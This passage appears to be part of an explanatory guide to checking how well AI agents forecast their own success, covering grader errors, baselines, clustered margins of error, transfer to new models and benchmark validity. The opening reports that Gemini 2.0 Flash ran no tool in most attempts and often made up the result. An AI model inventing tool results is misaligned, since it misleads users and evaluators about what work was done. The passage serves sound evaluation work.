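On the same 306 attempts, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with the word-matching grader and 5.6% with the program. In 94% of these attempts it ran no tool, and it often made up the result. A forecast of 63% would match the first score almost exactly but would be 57 points above the second.

The buyer should therefore read some of the conversations. If the company's grader gets one verdict in ten wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of its mistakes.

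### Which partners the company held out

"New customers" could mean real people, a different language model, or the same model with new names and orders. The buyer should ask which types of partners the company kept out of training and calibration, and whether it changed anything after seeing the results with those partners.

The company should also report the agent's results with familiar customers. If the agent forecasts 62% success with them too but actually succeeds with 90%, its forecast doesn't change with the type of customer. The close match with the new customers is then a coincidence, and it may not hold for the next group, which could be easier or harder.

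### Which simple baselines it beat

A forecast is useful only if it adds to what a supervisor already knows. The simplest baseline is to always forecast the average success rate. For the company, that would have meant forecasting 60% every time, which would have given an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, so a gap of two points is not evidence of skill.

The company couldn't have known the 60% rate before the test, so the buyer should also score the constant forecast the company would have used, which is the 90% rate from familiar customers. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.33. An agent that scores between 0.24 and 0.33 did better than always forecasting 90%, but no better than always forecasting 60%.

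In Hathidara's live tests on household tasks, the trained agents' forecasts were only a little better than always predicting the average success rate. Over the first three steps of each attempt, training lowered the Brier score from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157, while a constant forecast at the success rate for those steps would have scored 0.161.

A baseline that uses only task difficulty is harder to beat. The buyer forecasts each request using the agent's success rate on that request in other conversations, and ignores the customer. In the earlier example with 200 episodes, forecasts based only on the request had an AUROC of 0.68, so the company's 0.70 may reflect almost nothing about its customers. The success rates must come from conversations outside the test, or the baseline will include some of the outcomes it is supposed to predict.

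The third baseline is position in the episode, which matters when the agent updates its forecast as it works. Hathidara also trained agents on recorded attempts and compared their forecasts with those of a model that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The table gives the AUROC for each. The last column shows how well the trained agents' forecasts ranked attempts after Hathidara removed the effects of step number and length.

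| Tasks | Untrained agent | Trained agent | Step number and length | Trained agent, effects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| Text adventures | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| Online shopping | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

On two of the three sets of tasks, a supervisor would have done better to count the trained agent's steps than to use its forecasts. The forecasts did contain some information beyond the step count, since the last column is above 0.5 throughout, while the untrained agent scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on the same measure. But reporting only the first two columns would have greatly overstated what the agent had learned about its own chances.

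Some companies claim that their agent makes fewer mistakes because it declines tasks it doubts. Declining any tasks reduces the number of wrong answers, so the agent should be compared with one that declines the same number at random. Gurram tested a set of rules that made GPT-4o-mini decline a third of its tasks. The share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%, but declining at random would have reduced it to 37.1%. About 19 points of the 23-point drop therefore came from answering fewer tasks.

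Those figures rely on the word-matching grader. When Gurram used the program instead, the rules did worse than chance. The agent declined 186 tasks under the rules. Without the rules, it had answered 100 of those tasks incorrectly, whereas a random 186 would have included about 130 wrong answers.

### How uncertain the scores are

Two conversations with the same customer tend to turn out alike, because a customer who is impatient in one will probably be impatient in the other. The second conversation therefore gives us less information than a conversation with someone new. The within-partner correlation, ρ, measures how similar the outcomes are for the same partner. It is 0 if knowing one outcome doesn't help predict another, and 1 if all conversations with the same partner end the same way.

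Suppose each partner has m episodes and the overall success rate is p. If the episodes were independent, the number of successes with one partner would have a variance of m × p(1 − p). Correlation adds ρ × p(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of episodes, so the total is

m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be with independent episodes, so N episodes carry as much information about the success rate as

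N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The company has 20 customers with ten conversations each. With a correlation of 0.2, its 200 conversations are worth 200 / 2.8, or about 71. The 95% margin around a 60% success rate is 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 71), or 11 points. A calculation that treated all 200 as independent would give 7.

A correlation of 0.2 is less extreme than it may sound. It would arise if the agent succeeded 82% of the time with half its customers and 38% with the other half. The table shows what other designs would achieve with the same correlation.

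| Partners | Episodes with each | Total episodes | Worth | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71 | 11 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 111 | 9 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 7 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 | 10 |

Five times as many conversations with the same 20 customers would narrow the margin of error by only about one point. No number of conversations with those customers would give a more precise estimate than 100 independent ones.

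If the company's forecasts varied little between customers, its two-point gap also has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the agent could be anywhere from nine points underconfident to 13 points overconfident. To narrow the margin to five points, the company would need about 133 customers with five conversations each.

For AUROC and ECE, which the formula doesn't cover, the buyer can draw 20 customers at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score from all their conversations. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives an approximate interval. Drawing individual conversations instead would make the interval too narrow. When many partners attempt the same few requests, results on one request are also correlated, and the resampling has to allow for that.

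Forecasts made at every step of an attempt are not independent, since an attempt with 30 steps has 30 forecasts but only one outcome. Hathidara resampled whole tasks for the live agents but individual steps for the recorded attempts, and acknowledges that resampling steps understates the uncertainty of the recorded results. Seshadri and colleagues, whose participants each attempted four tasks, compared groups with generalized estimating equations, which are designed for repeated observations.

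Even a correct margin applies only to partners of the same kind as those tested. If one language model played all 20 customers, the company's 11-point margin does not estimate how much results might differ with another model.

### Whether the result holds on a new system

Companies often replace the model behind an agent, and forecasts that were accurate for the old model may be wrong for the new one. YanZe Cao (2026) tested a related problem in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, using a separate program that reads an agent's actions and the feedback so far, then estimates its chances of success and failure. When either estimate reaches 95%, the program predicts that outcome, and the developer could stop the attempt to save money.

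Cao used 4,989 recorded attempts by ten agents at software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Cao trained the program on nine agents' attempts and had it judge the tenth's, repeating this for each agent. A second test left out two agents at a time, in all 45 possible pairs. The same trained program judged both agents in a pair, so retraining couldn't explain a difference between them. For this comparison, Cao adjusted the program's confidence for each new agent's true success rate, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

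| Result | Verdicts of success | Verdicts of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, one agent left out | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| Share correct, one agent left out | 94.6% | 85.4% |
| Median difference in error between two new agents | 1.8 points | 3.9 points |
| Largest persistent overconfidence | 13.8 points (GPT-5-mini) | 11.1 points (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Confidence in success transferred well on average. The failure verdicts had low accuracy partly because of one agent, Gemini 3 Pro, which accounts for 25 of the 52 wrong ones. Every attempt recorded for it counted as a success, which may be a data error. With Gemini 3 Pro excluded, about 92% of the failure verdicts were correct, and the program was overconfident by about four points.

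The median differences between pairs were below the five points that Cao had set in advance as a sign of a widespread problem. But when the program was confident that GPT-5-mini would succeed or that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail, it was wrong far more often than its confidence implied. Both errors remained when Cao changed the other agents in training, resampled the tasks and lowered the 95% threshold.

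This is good evidence that the errors are real for these recorded attempts, but it is weaker than it looks. GPT-5-mini was judged overconfidently in all nine of its pairs, yet those results come from the same attempts and from programs with largely the same training data. Cao also selected the two errors from 20 combinations of agent and verdict, so their size may be partly due to luck.

Cao then repeated the procedure on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, with 29 agents that used the same software. For the 27 agents with enough failure verdicts to assess, the median error was one point. The program never reached 95% confidence that GPT-5-mini would succeed, so Cao couldn't test that error. For Claude Opus 4.6, the program gave 45 failure verdicts on 14 tasks and was overconfident by 6.2 points, with an interval from −10.9 to 25.6. TerminalBench therefore neither confirms nor rules out the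 two errors.

A buyer should ask for results from the exact version of the agent on sale, because a good average across other versions can hide a bad result for that one. Cao changed the agent and not its partner, but an average across many new partners can also hide bad results with one difficult kind of partner.

### How errors in the test add up

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) argues that errors in successive parts of a test compound. Caban gives the tasks, the simulated users and the grading each a validity score from 0 to 1, and treats the product as an upper limit on the validity of the whole test. Grading includes the statistics that researchers use to check their graders. If the three parts lose 30%, 20% and 25% of their validity, the limit is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.42. Caban presents this as a conceptual model, without a proof.

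Some figures Caban puts into the model don't match the studies they come from. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because the tasks it passes are deliberately impossible and the correct result is to leave the records unchanged. The share is 6% for the shop tasks, but Caban uses 38% for them. *UTBoost* (2025) describes how extra tests and a better program for reading their results changed the leaderboards for two versions of SWE-bench, and Caban swaps the figures for the two versions.

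| Input | Caban's figure | Figure in the cited study | Caban's score | Score with the cited figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop tasks passed by doing nothing | 38% | 6% | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Positions changed, SWE-bench Verified | 41% | 24.4% | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Simulator's ECE, Standard American English | 11.7 points | 11.7 points | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Simulator's ECE, African American Vernacular English | 20.3 points | 20.3 points | 0.80 | 0.80 |

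Caban recommends redesigning a test if the product is 0.30 or less, so the corrections can change whether a test needs redesigning. For example, if grading scored 0.50, the product for the shop tasks with Standard American English speakers would be 0.27 with Caban's inputs and 0.41 with the corrected ones.

The inputs also measure different things, so their product has no clear meaning. One concerns changes in leaderboard position, and another concerns faulty tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the top two agents went from 55% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%, so a small change in scores changed the ranking.

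For a success rate, it is clearer to add the errors and keep their signs:

recorded rate − real rate = simulator error + grader error + sampling error

In the running example, the agent succeeds with 60% of real customers and 90% of simulated ones, so the simulator error is +30 points. A grader that gets one verdict in ten wrong at random would record the 90% as 82%, an error of −8 points. The two errors partly cancel, leaving the recorded rate 22 points too high on average. With 20 simulated customers, ten conversations each, and a correlation of 0.2 between conversations with the same customer, the sampling margin is nine points either way.

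A developer who recorded 82% would therefore have an interval from 73% to 91%, which includes the agent's forecast of 90% but excludes the true rate of 60%.

Simulated tools can add errors too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports seven defects in 34 record-changing tools from four benchmarks. One tool adds data to a suspended phone line, and the benchmark rewards the agent for this. When the researchers repaired the tool, the same evaluator marked the result as a failure.

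Caban's point about consistency holds up better than the multiplication. A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same attempt, so its consistency is no evidence that it is right. Agreement between people can also mislead. Three people labelled 100 of Gurram's attempts and all agreed on 91. On 18 attempts, their majority verdict differed from that of Gurram's program. The correct tool results supported the program on 16 of these and the people on none, and two were unclear. The people had seen only the vague references, so they all lacked the same information.

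### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| One calibration error for all partners together | Overconfidence with some partners may cancel underconfidence with others |
| The same average forecast for familiar and unfamiliar partners | A good match with the new partners may be luck |
| One language model played every new partner | The result may not hold for other models or for people |
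| No comparison with a constant, task difficulty or step number | The forecast may add nothing to what a supervisor knows |
| Fewer errors, with no comparison to declining at random | The agent may simply be answering less often |
| Many episodes with few partners, treated as independent | The true margin of error is wider |
| One average over several new systems | The forecast may be badly wrong for one of them |
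| No check of the grader against correct results | The forecast may match the grader's mistakes |
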